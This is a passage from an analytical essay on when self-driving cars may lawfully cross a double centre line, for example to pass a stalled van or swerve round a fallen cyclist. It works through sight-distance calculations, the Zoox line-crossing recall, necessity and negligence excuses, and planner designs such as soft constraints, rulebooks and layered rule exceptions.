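Suppose the law allows the crossing and the ADS has correctly identified a stalled van. To pass it, the ADS must drive about 40 m in the oncoming lane, including the swing out and back. At 8 m/s (18 mph), that takes 5 seconds. An oncoming car at 14 m/s (31 mph) covers 70 m in the same time. The ADS therefore needs to see at least 40 + 70 = 110 m of clear road when it pulls out.

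With exactly 110 m, the two cars would reach the same point just as the self-driving car got back into its lane, so it also needs a margin. The Uniform Vehicle Code's 200 feet (about 61 m) is a reasonable choice, even though the rule covers only overtaking moving vehicles. RSS gives almost the same safe distance between these two cars, about 59 m, with the response time, acceleration and braking figures used earlier for passing the van.

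Starting from rest makes the manoeuvre take longer. A car that has stopped where it will cross, then accelerates at 2 m/s² to 8 m/s, needs 7 seconds to cover the 40 m. A faster oncoming car also increases the clear distance needed, as the table shows.

| Self-driving car | Oncoming car | Time in the oncoming lane | Clear view with no margin | Clear view with a 61 m margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already at 8 m/s | 14 m/s | 5 s | 110 m | 171 m |
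| Starting from rest | 14 m/s | 7 s | 138 m | 199 m |
| Already at 8 m/s | 20 m/s | 5 s | 140 m | 201 m |
| Starting from rest | 20 m/s | 7 s | 180 m | 241 m |

The ADS has to allow for the fastest car that might plausibly appear, and not just for one at the speed limit.

The van itself can block the view. Suppose it is 2 m wide and both vehicles are in the middle of a 3.5 m lane. A sensor in the middle of the car's roof, 5 m behind the van, can see the middle of the oncoming lane only as far as about 17 m ahead. If the car moves left until its side reaches the line, the sensor can see about 55 m. From 31 m behind the van, it could see 110 m without moving sideways. So a car that pulls up close behind the van, as it would in an ordinary queue, loses most of the view it needs to pull out. It would do better to stop well back, or to move left early while it is still rolling.

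Passing a cyclist takes longer than the cyclist's size suggests, because the cyclist keeps moving. A car travelling at 8 m/s that needs to gain 20 m on a cyclist doing 10 mph spends 5.7 seconds in the oncoming lane and needs a clear view of about 125 m, with no margin. For a cyclist doing 12 mph, the time rises to 7.6 seconds and the view to about 167 m. Because 2 mph adds this much time and distance, the British 10 mph limit is less arbitrary than it may look.

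Many double lines mark roads where drivers can't see this far. The Hong Kong Transport Department's *double white lines* says the territory uses them where the view of the road is limited. If the view is only 90 m, the ADS can't safely pass the van in any of the cases in the table, even if an exception allows the crossing. The Uniform Vehicle Code would still permit it if no oncoming vehicle was close enough to be a hazard, but the ADS can't yield to a vehicle it can't see. D'Amato and colleagues warn that a driver who moves into a hidden area may be negligent, because nobody can tell beforehand how much harm the move might cause.

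On a straight city street, by contrast, a car that can see 250 m of empty road has enough room to pass in every case in the table. The double line then adds little information about the danger beyond what the car's sensors provide, so a ban without exceptions does the least for safety here.

### The risks of waiting

A car that waits behind the van also creates some risk. Someone may run into the back of the queue, or other drivers may lose patience and overtake the car and the van together, often without a good view of the road.

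Each waiting car, if it is 5 m long with a 5 m gap, adds 10 m to the distance an overtaking driver must travel in the oncoming lane. At 8 m/s this takes another 1.25 seconds, during which an oncoming car at 14 m/s covers 17.5 m. The overtaking driver therefore needs another 27.5 m of clear road for each waiting car. To pass the van, the self-driving car and three more cars, a driver already moving at 8 m/s would need 220 m with no margin, and the five vehicles would block the driver's view.

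There is little evidence of how often drivers cross a double line to pass an obstacle. In *Can you overtake cyclists on double white lines?* (Ross, 2023), a British motorist describes long queues behind cyclists on roads with double white lines and says that some drivers cross the lines to get past. This is one person's observation and includes no crash rate, but it makes it unwise to assume that other drivers will wait just because a self-driving car does.

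Whether a self-driving car should cross the line depends heavily on how far it can see. If it can see 250 m of clear road but waits, it leaves the drivers behind to pass over a longer distance, usually with a worse view. If it can see only 80 m, pulling out could cause a head-on collision, and the car should stay where it is, preferably with its hazard lights on and help on the way. Before pulling out, it has to check behind, because a driver further back may already have done so.

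### Zoox's unnecessary crossings

A fleet can also cross lines too readily. In December 2025 Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, recalled the software on 332 vehicles because they had crossed lane lines unnecessarily at or near intersections. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) contains the company's account. In the first case listed, on 26 August, a robotaxi made a wide right turn, went partly into the opposing lane and stopped briefly in front of oncoming traffic.

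Zoox then searched its field data and found 62 unnecessary crossings, partial or complete, up to 5 December, or about four a week. None caused a collision, but an oncoming driver might not have noticed a stopped vehicle in time. The report gives no mileage, so the 62 cases can't be converted to a rate per mile or compared with human drivers, who also cross the line unnecessarily.

Zoox named three kinds of cause: "mislabeled double parked vehicles", unexpected changes of route, and badly executed attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic. The first is an example of the classification problem. The report doesn't explain how the labels were wrong, but software that mistook a queue at a junction for a row of double-parked vehicles might try to go round it.

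The obstruction exception in the Uniform Vehicle Code lifts the no-passing zone, the ban near blind crests and the ban within 100 feet of an intersection. A planner that mislabelled a queue as an obstruction would therefore lose all three protections in a place where it needed them. An engineer could reduce this risk by keeping the clear-view requirement as a separate check that applies whatever the label.

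The attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic resemble Waymo's failures with school buses. Keeping an intersection clear is sensible and often legally required, but it doesn't justify stopping in front of oncoming cars.

Zoox released a partial fix on 7 November and updated all its vehicles on public roads by 19 December. If such software is set to require more evidence before labelling a vehicle as double-parked, the car will drive round fewer queues but wait longer behind vans that really are parked.

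## Necessity and other legal excuses for breaking a rule

A self-driving car that crosses a double line in California to get around a stalled van commits an infraction, because the state's rule has no exception for obstacles. Under Rizaldi and Althoff's scheme, it would also be the one to blame for any resulting crash. Courts have long cleared people who broke a rule for a good enough reason, but nearly all the reasons they accept involve danger, and a car waiting behind a van usually isn't in danger.

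### Florida's six conditions

D'Amato and colleagues base their account of the necessity defence on Florida's standard jury instruction. The Florida Supreme Court authorised the instruction's wording in *In re Standard Jury Instructions in Criminal Cases* (2014) without ruling on whether it states the law correctly.

Suppose a self-driving car is doing 20 m/s (45 mph) on a road with a double centre line when a cyclist falls into its lane 30 m ahead. The oncoming lane is empty. With a response time of half a second and braking of 7 m/s², the car needs nearly 39 m to stop, so if it only braked it would hit the cyclist at about 25 mph. Instead it swerves across the line, misses the cyclist and returns to its lane. Florida's six conditions apply as follows:

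1. The defendant reasonably believed in a danger that he or she had not intentionally caused. The sensors detected a person in the lane, and nobody at the company wanted the cyclist to fall.
2. The danger threatened significant harm to the defendant or someone else. An impact at 25 mph could kill a cyclist.
3. The harm was real, imminent and impending. The car would have reached the cyclist in about a second and a half.
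4. The defendant had no reasonable way to avoid the danger except by committing the offence. Braking was not enough, and there was no room on the right. If the cyclist had fallen 45 m ahead, the car could have stopped in its lane and the defence would fail.
5. The defendant committed the offence in order to avoid the danger. The car's log should show that it was keeping to its lane until it detected the cyclist.
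6. The harm avoided outweighs the harm caused. Crossing an empty lane hurt nobody.

The defence covers the crossing only while the danger lasts. If the car stayed on the wrong side to overtake a few more vehicles, its operator would need another excuse for that part of the trip.

The defence could succeed even if the danger wasn't real, provided that the defendant actually believed in it and a reasonably cautious person would have too. This test is awkward to apply when a driverless car swerves for a shadow that looks like a cyclist. The people at the company knew nothing about the shadow until afterwards, so a court would have to treat the software's classification as their belief. That belief would not be reasonable if the software made a mistake that no attentive person would make.

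Necessity is an affirmative defence, so whoever raises it admits that the car crossed the line. But under Florida's jury instruction for criminal trials, jurors must acquit if they have a reasonable doubt about whether the defendant acted out of necessity. The instruction would rarely apply to a line crossing, because most traffic tickets never reach a jury.

### The motorcyclist who could have telephoned

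*People v. Morris* (1987) gives D'Amato and colleagues much less support than they suggest for their claim that avoiding human harm can be a defence to speeding. They describe the Californian case as reckless driving on the way to a hospital, but the Appellate Department of the Superior Court of California upheld the conviction of a motorcyclist who was riding home. Ronald Morris had run a red light and a stop sign, pulled away from a police motorcycle doing about 70 mph, and passed cars in the bicycle lane. He testified that he had received a message about a medical emergency and believed that his girlfriend was having a miscarriage. He had mentioned none of this to the officer who stopped him.

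The court held that a reckless driver can't plead necessity on the ground that someone outside the vehicle needs medical help. Morris had the lawful alternative of telephoning for an ambulance, whose lights and siren would have warned other people on the road.

D'Amato and colleagues quote the judge's remark that nobody should have to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". The judge was talking about a different situation, in which the person who needs a hospital is the driver or a passenger. The court thought that such a driver should be allowed to raise the defence, but it didn't have to decide the point.

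That remark would cover a robotaxi whose passenger has a heart attack. But the car can call an ambulance immediately, so its operator would have to show that neither waiting for one nor driving to the hospital lawfully was a reasonable alternative. Dutch courts may be more lenient. According to D'Amato and colleagues, Prakken pointed to cases in which courts accepted running a red light to take an injured person to hospital.

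### When breaking the rule is the safer course

In a civil case, the court has to decide whether breaking the rule was careless. In *Tedla v. Ellman* (1939), a New York Court of Appeals case, Anna Tedla and her brother John Bachek were walking along a divided highway on a dark December evening, pushing baby carriages full of junk. A 1933 statute required pedestrians to keep left of the centre line so that they faced oncoming traffic, but Tedla and Bachek kept right. A state policeman testified that very few cars were going their way, while Sunday-night traffic in the other direction was very heavy. A car hit them from behind, injuring Tedla and killing Bachek.

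The jury blamed the driver alone. On appeal, the defendants argued that the two pedestrians were automatically negligent because they had broken the statute. At the time, a finding that they were negligent would have barred any compensation. The court rejected this argument five to two. Judge Lehman distinguished rules that require a safeguard, such as lights on a vehicle, from rules of the road. Obeying a lighting rule can't add to the danger, so a driver who carelessly breaks it is negligent. A rule of the road coordinates traffic under usual conditions, and following it strictly in unusual ones may "defeat the purpose of the rule and produce catastrophic results". Someone who breaks a rule of the road without good cause is still at fault.

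Engineers could use this distinction to treat the rules on headlights and brake lights as absolute. The rule on double lines, however, is a rule of the road, and the opinion quotes a legal authority that would permit driving on the wrong side when this is likely to prevent the kind of accident the rule exists to prevent.

*Tedla* is also more generous than Florida's necessity defence, because it required only that the unlawful side of the road be safer, not that a collision be imminent. But the court decided only that the pair were not automatically negligent, and left open whether the police could have fined them.

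According to another authority quoted in the opinion, a person who keeps "too rigidly" to a rule of the road may be at fault if departing from it might have prevented the injury. The researcher Noah Goodall imagines such a lawsuit set in 2034. A drunken man trips and falls in front of a driverless car, and his family sues the manufacturer because the car didn't swerve across a double yellow line.

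Such a claim conflicts with section 16 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, under which nobody is negligent for failing to take a precaution that would have required breaking a statute. A court could avoid the conflict by reading an unwritten emergency exception into the statute, so that swerving would not break it.

Section 15 of the *Restatement* lists five excuses that prevent a violation from counting as negligence. The table shows how each might apply to a self-driving car.

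| Excuse | Possible example |
|---|---|
| The violation was reasonable given the person's childhood, disability or physical incapacity | Probably none, since a court would more likely treat a failed sensor as a defect |
| The person took reasonable care to comply | The car brakes early for a red light but slides over the line on ice it could not detect |
| The person neither knew nor should have known the facts that made the law apply | A parked lorry hides a new stop sign that is not yet on the car's map |
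| The authorities presented the requirement to the public in a confusing way | Old and new lane markings overlap at roadworks |
| Obeying would have involved a greater risk of physical harm | A cyclist falls in front of the car and the other lane is empty |

The 1965 *Restatement* had a separate excuse for emergencies. According to the Climate Change and Public Health Law Site's *Restatement 6.04*, it could cover a driver who goes onto the left side of the road to avoid a child who darts out, but only if the emergency was "not due to his own misconduct".

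These excuses are a strong reason to reject the premise that a vehicle is to blame whenever it breaks a rule. In the fallen cyclist example, the car clearly broke a rule, but its maker would have a good defence to both a criminal charge and a negligence claim.

### The Exceptional Driving Principles

D'Amato and colleagues turned this law into four principles for programming an ADS:

- **Principle 0:** The ADS maintains a strict duty of care to each road user. It may not breach its duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another.
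- **Principle 1:** The ADS sets aside a specific traffic rule when this is necessary to avoid or lessen an imminent collision. It must have no lawful way to avoid the collision, it must predict that obeying would cause greater harm, and it must not breach its duty of care to anyone else.
- **Principle 2A:** Where a rule is explicit, the ADS obeys it unless Principle 1 applies.
- **Principle 2B:** Where a rule requires judgement, the ADS plans manoeuvres that help it or other road users keep moving, as long as they don't create an unreasonable risk.

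Under Principle 1, for example, a car could exceed the speed limit to avoid an oncoming vehicle if braking would not prevent the crash.

The principle simplifies the necessity defence by counting any collision, however minor, as harm. The software therefore doesn't have to predict how badly a crash would injure someone, which D'Amato and colleagues thought no system could do accurately. But the principle also treats a 3 mph bump the same as a fatal crash, whereas Florida's necessity defence requires a threat of significant harm to a person.

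They define "imminent" more strictly. A collision is imminent only if the planner predicts that another road user or object will touch the car, with a small allowance for sensor error. Coming too close is not enough, so if another driver cuts in and leaves an unsafe gap, the car has to restore the gap without breaking the traffic code. Before breaking a rule, the car must also predict that by the end of the manoeuvre it will be obeying the code again or will have reached a safe state.

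### Stuck without an emergency

Under these principles, a car in California waits behind a van, because no collision is imminent and the state's rule is explicit. D'Amato and colleagues accept that strict compliance may make self-driving cars less mobile than human drivers, and propose that developers ask regulators to change such a rule.

The necessity defence leads to the same result. Someone may eventually run into the queue, but under Florida's instruction a threat of future harm is not enough. The car's operator also has lawful alternatives, such as calling the police or a tow truck.

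If the car may cross the line only when a collision is imminent, permission can come too late. Suppose a lorry approaches the waiting car from behind at 14 m/s and is 40 m away when it becomes clear that the driver hasn't noticed the queue. Principle 1 now allows the car to cross the line if the other lane is empty. But the lorry will arrive in about 2.9 seconds, and by then a car accelerating from rest at 2 m/s² will have moved only about 8 m. It probably can't get its whole length out of the lane. The car could have passed the van calmly a minute earlier, but the principle would not have allowed it.

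Civil law is more flexible here. If the van has stalled just beyond a blind bend, the operator could use the last excuse listed in the *Restatement* and argue that waiting there was riskier than crossing. That excuse fails too on a straight road where waiting would only cause delay.

German law might allow the car to act a little earlier than Florida law would. Section 34 of the German Criminal Code justifies an act that averts a present danger to a person, property or another legal interest. There must be no other way to avert the danger, and the interest protected must substantially outweigh the one harmed. A parallel provision covers minor offences, including most traffic violations. Hefendehl's lecture notes, *Vorlesung Strafrecht Allgemeiner Teil* (2023), define a present danger as a situation that gives serious reason to fear harm unless someone acts soon. A queue growing back towards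 a blind bend could meet this definition before any vehicle was about to hit it.

Mitsch (2018), in *Probleme der Kollisionsfälle beim autonomen Fahren*, criticises the German debate about self-driving cars for concentrating on how to weigh the competing interests, with little or no attention to whether a danger is present and whether there is another way to avert it. These two requirements matter most in the case of the stalled van, because a delay is hardly a danger in itself and the operator can usually call for help. Hefendehl adds that official help normally takes priority when someone is defending a public interest, and keeping traffic moving seems to be one. So a car in Germany would probably have to wait as well, at least until help had proved too slow to deal with a real danger.

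Changing the rule is the simplest solution, and California could copy the Uniform Vehicle Code's exception for obstructions. But this doesn't help a car that is stuck now, and a company that operates in several states with strict rules would have to persuade each state to change its rule.

### Deciding years in advance

A human driver decides in an instant to swerve round a cyclist, whereas a self-driving car swerves because engineers decided, perhaps years earlier, that it should in that situation. Whether those engineers can plead necessity depends partly on why the law recognises the defence. In *Killing by Autonomous Vehicles and the Legal Doctrine of Necessity*, the philosopher Santoni de Sio (2017) starts by distinguishing excuses from justifications. A bank clerk who hands over money at gunpoint has an excuse, because the act is still wrong but the threat clears the clerk of blame.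 Someone who destroys another person's property to escape a fire may have a justification, which makes the act lawful.

Some courts have treated necessity as an excuse for people whose will gave way under pressure. After the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank, for instance, passengers forced a man off a rope ladder because he was blocking their escape. Santoni de Sio argues that the defence could not cover programmed behaviour if this were its only basis, because a programmer at a desk is under no such pressure.

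But courts have accepted necessity for calm and deliberate acts. In 2000 the English Court of Appeal authorised surgeons to separate conjoined twins, knowing the operation would kill the weaker twin. Without it, both would have died within months. One of the judges explicitly relied on necessity. Santoni de Sio concludes that deciding in advance doesn't rule out the defence. The defendant would be the human being who has to answer for what the car did, such as the programmer, manufacturer or owner.

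The twins' case shows that necessity can cover a planned act, but it is weaker support for a private company's programming. The judges had medical evidence about two particular patients and gave permission before the surgeons acted, whereas a programmer writes a general instruction for strangers in situations that may never arise. Santoni de Sio recognises this difference and wants a public authority to decide when a car may deliberately hit someone. He also thinks it unacceptable to program cars to hit bystanders who would otherwise have been safe.

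Some philosophers would reject that limit because they think a car should save as many lives as possible. The dispute matters little when a car crosses an empty lane to miss a cyclist, since nobody ends up worse off. Santoni de Sio would go further and allow a car to damage property to protect people. He cites *Ruiz v. Forman* (1974), in which a court cleared a lorry driver who had damaged someone's property to avoid a collision.

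Whether necessity is a justification or an excuse also matters to a company's staff. Other people may help with a justified act, but an excuse protects only the person under pressure. A remote worker who approves an emergency crossing is not under that pressure, so the worker would need the crossing to be justified.

Under Florida's instruction, jurors judge the defendant by the circumstances at the time of the offence. In the cyclist example, the offence is crossing the line, and the danger was imminent at that moment. The engineers' planning for that danger should make no difference, just as a driver doesn't lose the defence by having practised emergency swerves.

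The fourth condition is a greater problem for the manufacturer. A driver with one second to react has few alternatives, but the manufacturer had several years in which it could have made the car slow down near cyclists or leave them more room. If a court counts those options as reasonable ways to avoid the danger, the defence becomes much harder to establish.

German law creates a similar difficulty. Besides the justification in section 34, it has a separate excuse for people who break the law to save themselves or someone close to them from danger, but a programmer writing code for strangers could hardly use it.

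Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) explore an "Ethical Knob" that would let passengers choose the car's ethical settings. This could change who has to raise the defence, but a passenger who adjusts the knob before setting off isn't acting in an emergency either.

A prosecutor might also argue that the manufacturer caused the emergency, because it foresaw the conflict and sold the car anyway. This argument should usually fail under Florida's wording, since the defence excludes only dangers that the defendant *intentionally* caused. A carmaker can foresee that cyclists will sometimes fall into the road without intending them to. D'Amato and colleagues state the condition more broadly, as a requirement that the defendant did not create the situation.

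The manufacturer would have a weaker excuse if its own design made the emergency likely. Suppose it programmed its cars to pass cyclists at 45 mph with half a metre to spare and relied on a last-second swerve to prevent crashes. Although it would not have intended any particular emergency, under the 1965 *Restatement* the emergency would be due to its own misconduct, and a jury could find it negligent for the close pass even if the swerve was justified.

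A company that foresaw the problem also has a weaker claim that its car, stuck behind a van, had no choice but to cross the line. If the company had recorded fifty such cases on the same street, it could have sent its cars another way, arranged faster help or asked the state to change the rule, and a court may well expect it to have done so.

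## Programming a vehicle to depart from a rule

Engineers have to put the double-line rule into the planner in some form, whatever a court might later excuse. They can make it a hard constraint, penalize crossing the line and have the planner weigh that penalty against delay, or rank the rule above some goals and below others. The table shows what a car would do under each approach when it is behind a stalled van and the oncoming lane is empty. The last column instead covers a case where a cyclist falls in front of the car too close for it to stop.

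| Encoding of the double line | Van will leave in 2 seconds | Van will stay for 10 minutes | Fallen cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | Waits | Waits | Brakes in its lane and hits the cyclist |
| Weighted cost | Waits | Crosses | Crosses |
| Ranked above progress but below avoiding collisions | Waits | Waits | Crosses |
| Ranked below both | Crosses | Crosses | Crosses |

The weighted cost in the table is 500 points for crossing the line, 1 point for each second of delay, and far more for hitting anyone. These figures are only an illustration.

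### Constraints and costs

In a 2015 chapter of *Autonomes Fahren*, Gerdes and Thornton considered a blocked lane. Their controller compares braking to a stop with passing on the left or the right, and picks the option with the lowest penalty. If both lane boundaries are hard constraints, or crossing them is heavily penalized, the car stops and cannot continue. Gerdes and Thornton pointed out that the car and the obstacle then form a larger obstacle for everyone behind.

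They showed that the car can get past if the lane boundaries are soft constraints, which the car can cross but incurs a penalty for crossing. The engineer can set a lower penalty where the road markings allow passing. Avoiding other vehicles remains a hard constraint, so no amount of delay would justify pulling out in front of an oncoming car.

With the illustrative figures, the car crosses only if the expected delay from waiting is more than 500 seconds. Time already lost doesn't count, but the expected delay can change as the car waits. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the van is making a one-minute delivery and a 10% chance that it has broken down and will stay for an hour. The expected delay is 414 seconds, so the car waits. If the van is still there after a minute, it has almost certainly broken down, so the expected delay rises to nearly an hour and the car crosses.

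The threshold depends on whose time the engineer counts. If four more cars are waiting behind and their delay counts equally, it falls from 500 seconds to 100. It also depends on the planner's time horizon. Over a ten-second horizon, waiting can add at most 10 points, so the 500-point penalty works exactly like a hard constraint unless other software estimates how long the van will stay.

Thornton's 2018 dissertation, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, weighs three objectives: following the planned path, avoiding obstacles and obeying traffic law. It uses virtue ethics to help choose the weights, and reports tests of a self-driving car on an obstructed two-lane road with a double yellow line.

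The weights also affect how the car crosses the line. In New Atlas' *Should autonomous vehicles be programmed to break the law?*, Thornton described a car that keeps its infraction small by passing as close to the obstacle as possible, which would be "very uncomfortable" for the passenger on that side. A 2 m wide car passing a van of the same width centred in a 3.5 m lane would cross the line by 1.45 m if it left a 20 cm gap, and by 2.25 m if it left 1 m. A heavy penalty for each centimetre over the line would therefore make the car pass closer to the van and to anyone opening its door.

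### Rulebooks

A ranking of rules does not set how much delay would justify crossing a line on the road. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) described a ranking system that the self-driving company nuTonomy used to specify its cars' behaviour.

Each rule in a rulebook is a function that gives every possible outcome a violation score. Zero means full compliance, and higher scores mean worse violations. For a 45 km/h speed limit, Censi and colleagues suggest counting the seconds above the limit, or multiplying those seconds by the largest excess. Under the second measure, six seconds of speeding with a peak of 55 km/h scores 60. If any speeding scored 1, the rule would not favor speeding as little as possible when a car had to speed. For a collision with people, they suggest using the kinetic energy transferred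 to human bodies as the score.

The rules also have an order of priority, but it can be incomplete. Two rules may share a rank, or the rulebook may leave their order unspecified. One path is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more than the other does, there is a higher-priority rule that it violates less. Because no outcome is strictly forbidden, a car that cannot obey every rule can still look for the least bad path, whereas a planner with only hard constraints would find no permitted path.

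In their double-line example, a car is going too fast to stop before an obstacle and can only get around it by crossing a double solid line. The rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing, so the car crosses. This is the same problem as the fallen cyclist. Another of their examples, which compares four paths, is closer to the stalled van because the car has time to stop.

| Path | Leaves the car blocked | Crosses the lane boundary | Comes too close to the obstacle |
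|---|---|---|---|
| Stop behind the obstacle | Yes | No | Yes |
| Squeeze past within the lane | No | No | Yes |
| Cross the boundary by a short path | No | Yes | No |
| Cross the boundary by a longer path | No | Yes | No |

Censi and colleagues give the rule against being blocked top priority and put path length at the bottom. Lane keeping and clearance are in between, and neither outranks the other. All three ways of getting past are therefore better than stopping, and the short crossing is better than the long one. Censi and colleagues deliberately leave open whether crossing is better than squeezing past. If a developer ranks clearance above lane keeping, the car crosses, and if the developer reverses them, it squeezes past. They got both results from the planner for their test car, a Renault Zoe.

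A car can't fit past a van stopped in the middle of a 3.5 m lane, so what it does depends on whether its software ranks getting past a blockage above staying in the lane. If so, the car leaves its lane as soon as the software classifies the lane as blocked. Otherwise, it waits until the van leaves.

Another of their tests shows that ranking outcomes by blame can make a crash worse. A car travelling at 9.5 m/s suddenly detected two vehicles about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards it, and couldn't stop in time. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave the car more room to slow down. When avoiding collisions that were the car's fault took priority over avoiding those someone else caused, it stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed. This choice is defensible because swerving would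 have meant hitting a driver who had done nothing wrong, but a manufacturer that mainly wanted to avoid blame would choose the same ranking.

nuTonomy's rulebooks had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that complete coverage of the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore, down to not scaring farm animals, would take about 200. Comparing 200 rules one by one would mean settling 19,900 pairs, but sorting them into a dozen priority groups, as Censi and colleagues propose, leaves only 66 pairs of groups to rank.

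They also proved that developers can add rules at the lowest priority, merge rules of equal rank, or rank rules whose order was left open, without reversing any preference the rulebook already fixed. A national authority could therefore set the most important priorities and let manufacturers fill in the rest. Merging can use a weighted sum, so a rulebook could put safety strictly first and still weigh crossing the double line against delay at a lower rank.

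### Exceptions in layers

Where the law itself allows a crossing, the engineer can add the exception to the rule instead of programming the car to break it. Manas and Paschke, in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, a 2023 workshop paper, did this with a rule about red lights. Their base rule requires a car at a red light to stop before the stop line. The exception lets it cross the line if a priority vehicle, such as an ambulance, is behind it. In their temporal logic, the complete rule requires that, at every moment when the car is at a junction with a red light, one of these is true:

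- the stop line is just ahead of the car and the car has stopped, or
- a priority vehicle is behind the car and the car crosses the stop line.

They tested this on simulated trajectories. In one, the car crossed the line to let the emergency vehicle through, and the checker accepted it. They then altered the trajectory so that the car stayed put and the emergency vehicle hit it, and said this violated the specification. But the formula as printed is true whenever the car has stopped at the line, whatever is behind it. It permits the car to move but doesn't require it to. It also doesn't check whether the junction is clear, so a car that made way for an ambulance by driving into cross traffic would comply.

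The later survey by Manas and colleagues illustrates the same framework with a case much closer to the van. The base rule forbids crossing a solid line, and the exception permits crossing to pass a stalled vehicle "if done with caution". A planner would need "caution" defined in numbers, such as the length of clear road the car must be able to see. An engineer could write that exception for a state that uses the Uniform Vehicle Code's wording and keep the line as a hard constraint everywhere else. California has no such exception, so the same code would misstate the law there.

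Manas and Paschke's program took about 2.7 seconds on average to check one rule. They thought this might be too slow to use while driving, and suggested running the check only when something unusual appears, such as a priority vehicle. The check would be fast enough for a car waiting behind a van, but too slow for one about to hit a cyclist.

### Whether people agree with the rankings

In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) tested a rulebook against public opinion. They recruited 65 people with at least 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America and showed them pairs of simulated videos. In each pair, a car handled the same traffic situation in two ways, and the viewer picked the more reasonable one. The study covered 92 situations and 1,682 pairs, with about 24 judgements per pair.

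Experts had written the 14-rule rulebook without seeing these data. It could not rank 118 of the pairs. On the others, it matched the crowd's overall preference 78.9% of the time, compared with 84.1% for the median participant. When the researchers added a small decision tree for the pairs the rulebook could not rank, accuracy ranged from 57% where viewers were almost evenly split to 87% where they largely agreed.

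This is a respectable result for a ranking that anyone can read, although about three-quarters of the participants agreed with the crowd more often than the combined model did. A random forest, a statistical model trained on the viewers' choices, did better, at 82.3%. But in one case, both it and a simpler trained model chose hitting a pedestrian over hitting a vehicle, while 29 of 34 viewers chose the opposite. The rulebook can't produce that error because its top rule is to avoid pedestrians.

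One pair of videos showed a weakness of strict ranking. In one, the car passed very close to a vehicle on its right; in the other, it strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The rulebook ranked keeping to the correct side above clearance, so it favoured the close pass. All 14 viewers who judged the pair disagreed. Helou and colleagues suggested ignoring violations of the higher rule that fall below a threshold learned from data. This would fix the example, but it brings back the kind of numerical trade-off that a ranking was supposed to avoid.

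The study offers little evidence about waiting behind a van, because none of the 14 rules concerns making progress. A car that stopped well short of the van and stayed there would violate none of them, so no other path could rank higher under this rulebook. The simulation also left out traffic lights and cyclists, and the videos didn't always show clearly whether the car had hit something.

*ScenicRules* (2026) tested a newer rulebook on the same data, which matched the crowd about 80% of the time. Rankings tuned to each situation did better than a single ranking. Fitting a ranking to each case should improve the match somewhat anyway, but it makes sense that people's priorities change with the circumstances. Few people would object to crossing a double line on a straight, empty road, but most people probably would object just before a bend. A public authority that wanted its rulebook to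 reflect this would have to approve many rankings or write the visibility of the road into the rules.

### Obedience, human driving and public choice

Engineers can build any of these systems, but they disagree about when a car should use one to break a rule. Gerdes told Stanford HAI that "the only basis" for breaking the law should be the need to avoid a collision. The Exceptional Driving Principles, which he helped write, turn this into instructions for a planner. His position seems to have become stricter since 2015, when he and Thornton presented soft constraints as a way to get past an obstacle that the car could have stopped behind.

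The main argument for strictness is that if a car may break a rule whenever the benefits seem large enough, its manufacturer has to judge those benefits, despite having a commercial interest in shorter trips. Allowing the car to break a rule only when a collision is imminent gives the manufacturer much less room to favour itself. But the car will then sometimes block a road that any careful driver could have cleared in seconds.

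Others think a self-driving car should follow the example of human drivers. According to Aptiv's *Structured AI and Rulebooks*, a car should behave "just as a safe human driver would" when a rule of the road conflicts with something more important, such as safety or local custom. Manas and colleagues note that a car that never edges forward at a four-way stop might wait there forever, because human drivers expect some assertiveness. They report that some people would let cars speed mildly or roll through stop signs, but they consider the tension between lawful and natural driving unresolved.

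Human-like driving could make a car easier to predict. *Ethics of automated vehicles* (Reed, Leiman and colleagues, 2021) cites research by Goodall in which other drivers ran into the back of automated vehicles 4.8 times as often as into human-driven ones. Goodall thought that where and when the cars stopped at junctions probably contributed. But Waymo's later driverless record does not show a higher rate of these crashes, which weakens the safety case for copying human infractions. People who follow the law also rely on others to follow it. A pedestrian who starts to cross because a car faces a stop sign needs the car to stop. Tesla had to recall a feature that let its cars roll through stop signs.

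The example of the stalled van supports human-like driving better than that of a rolling stop. Going around the van on a straight, empty road disadvantages no one, and it ends a blockage that could lead impatient drivers to attempt a riskier pass.

Reed and colleagues want society to set the trade-offs through an *ethical goal function*, a mathematical function that scores a car's possible actions by what people value, with road safety as the main aim. A government would define it after public deliberation, test it in simulation and revise it as evidence came in. The car would then take the highest-scoring action, even if this meant breaking a traffic rule. Reed and colleagues would probably apply the function all the time, because they doubt that anyone could define in advance which situations are exceptional enough to need it.

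They reject leaving the choice to manufacturers because each brand's vehicles could then behave differently, and because the developers they spoke to wanted clear guidance. They also reject leaving it to passengers, as with the "Ethical Knob", because a passenger's selfish setting could kill a pedestrian who would otherwise have lived.

The Law Commission of England and Wales received 178 responses from organisations and individuals to a consultation. Some respondents thought that automated cars should never speed. Others would allow it in limited cases, such as finishing an overtaking manoeuvre before an oncoming car arrived, and one suggestion was to limit the speeding to 5 or 10 seconds. Most would accept mounting the kerb as a last resort to avoid a collision, and a small majority would accept it to let an emergency vehicle pass, but only about a third would accept it to keep traffic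 moving.

A vehicle that mounts a kerb may endanger pedestrians, so the answers might be different for crossing into an empty oncoming lane. Even so, the answers suggest that many people would excuse a departure from the rules for safety but not for convenience. The respondents chose to take part and included many companies and public bodies, so their answers are a poor guide to what the public would decide.

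Reed and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had yet supplied such a goal function. Writing one would force a government to state, for example, how many seconds of delay justify crossing a double line. That openness is the proposal's main attraction, but a minister may not want to defend the number after a head-on crash. A legislature willing to let cars pass stalled vehicles can more easily add an exception to the double-line rule, which human drivers could use too. A goal function would be most useful in situations nobody foresaw, where it would also be hardest to check in advance.

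### Experts on overtaking a cyclist

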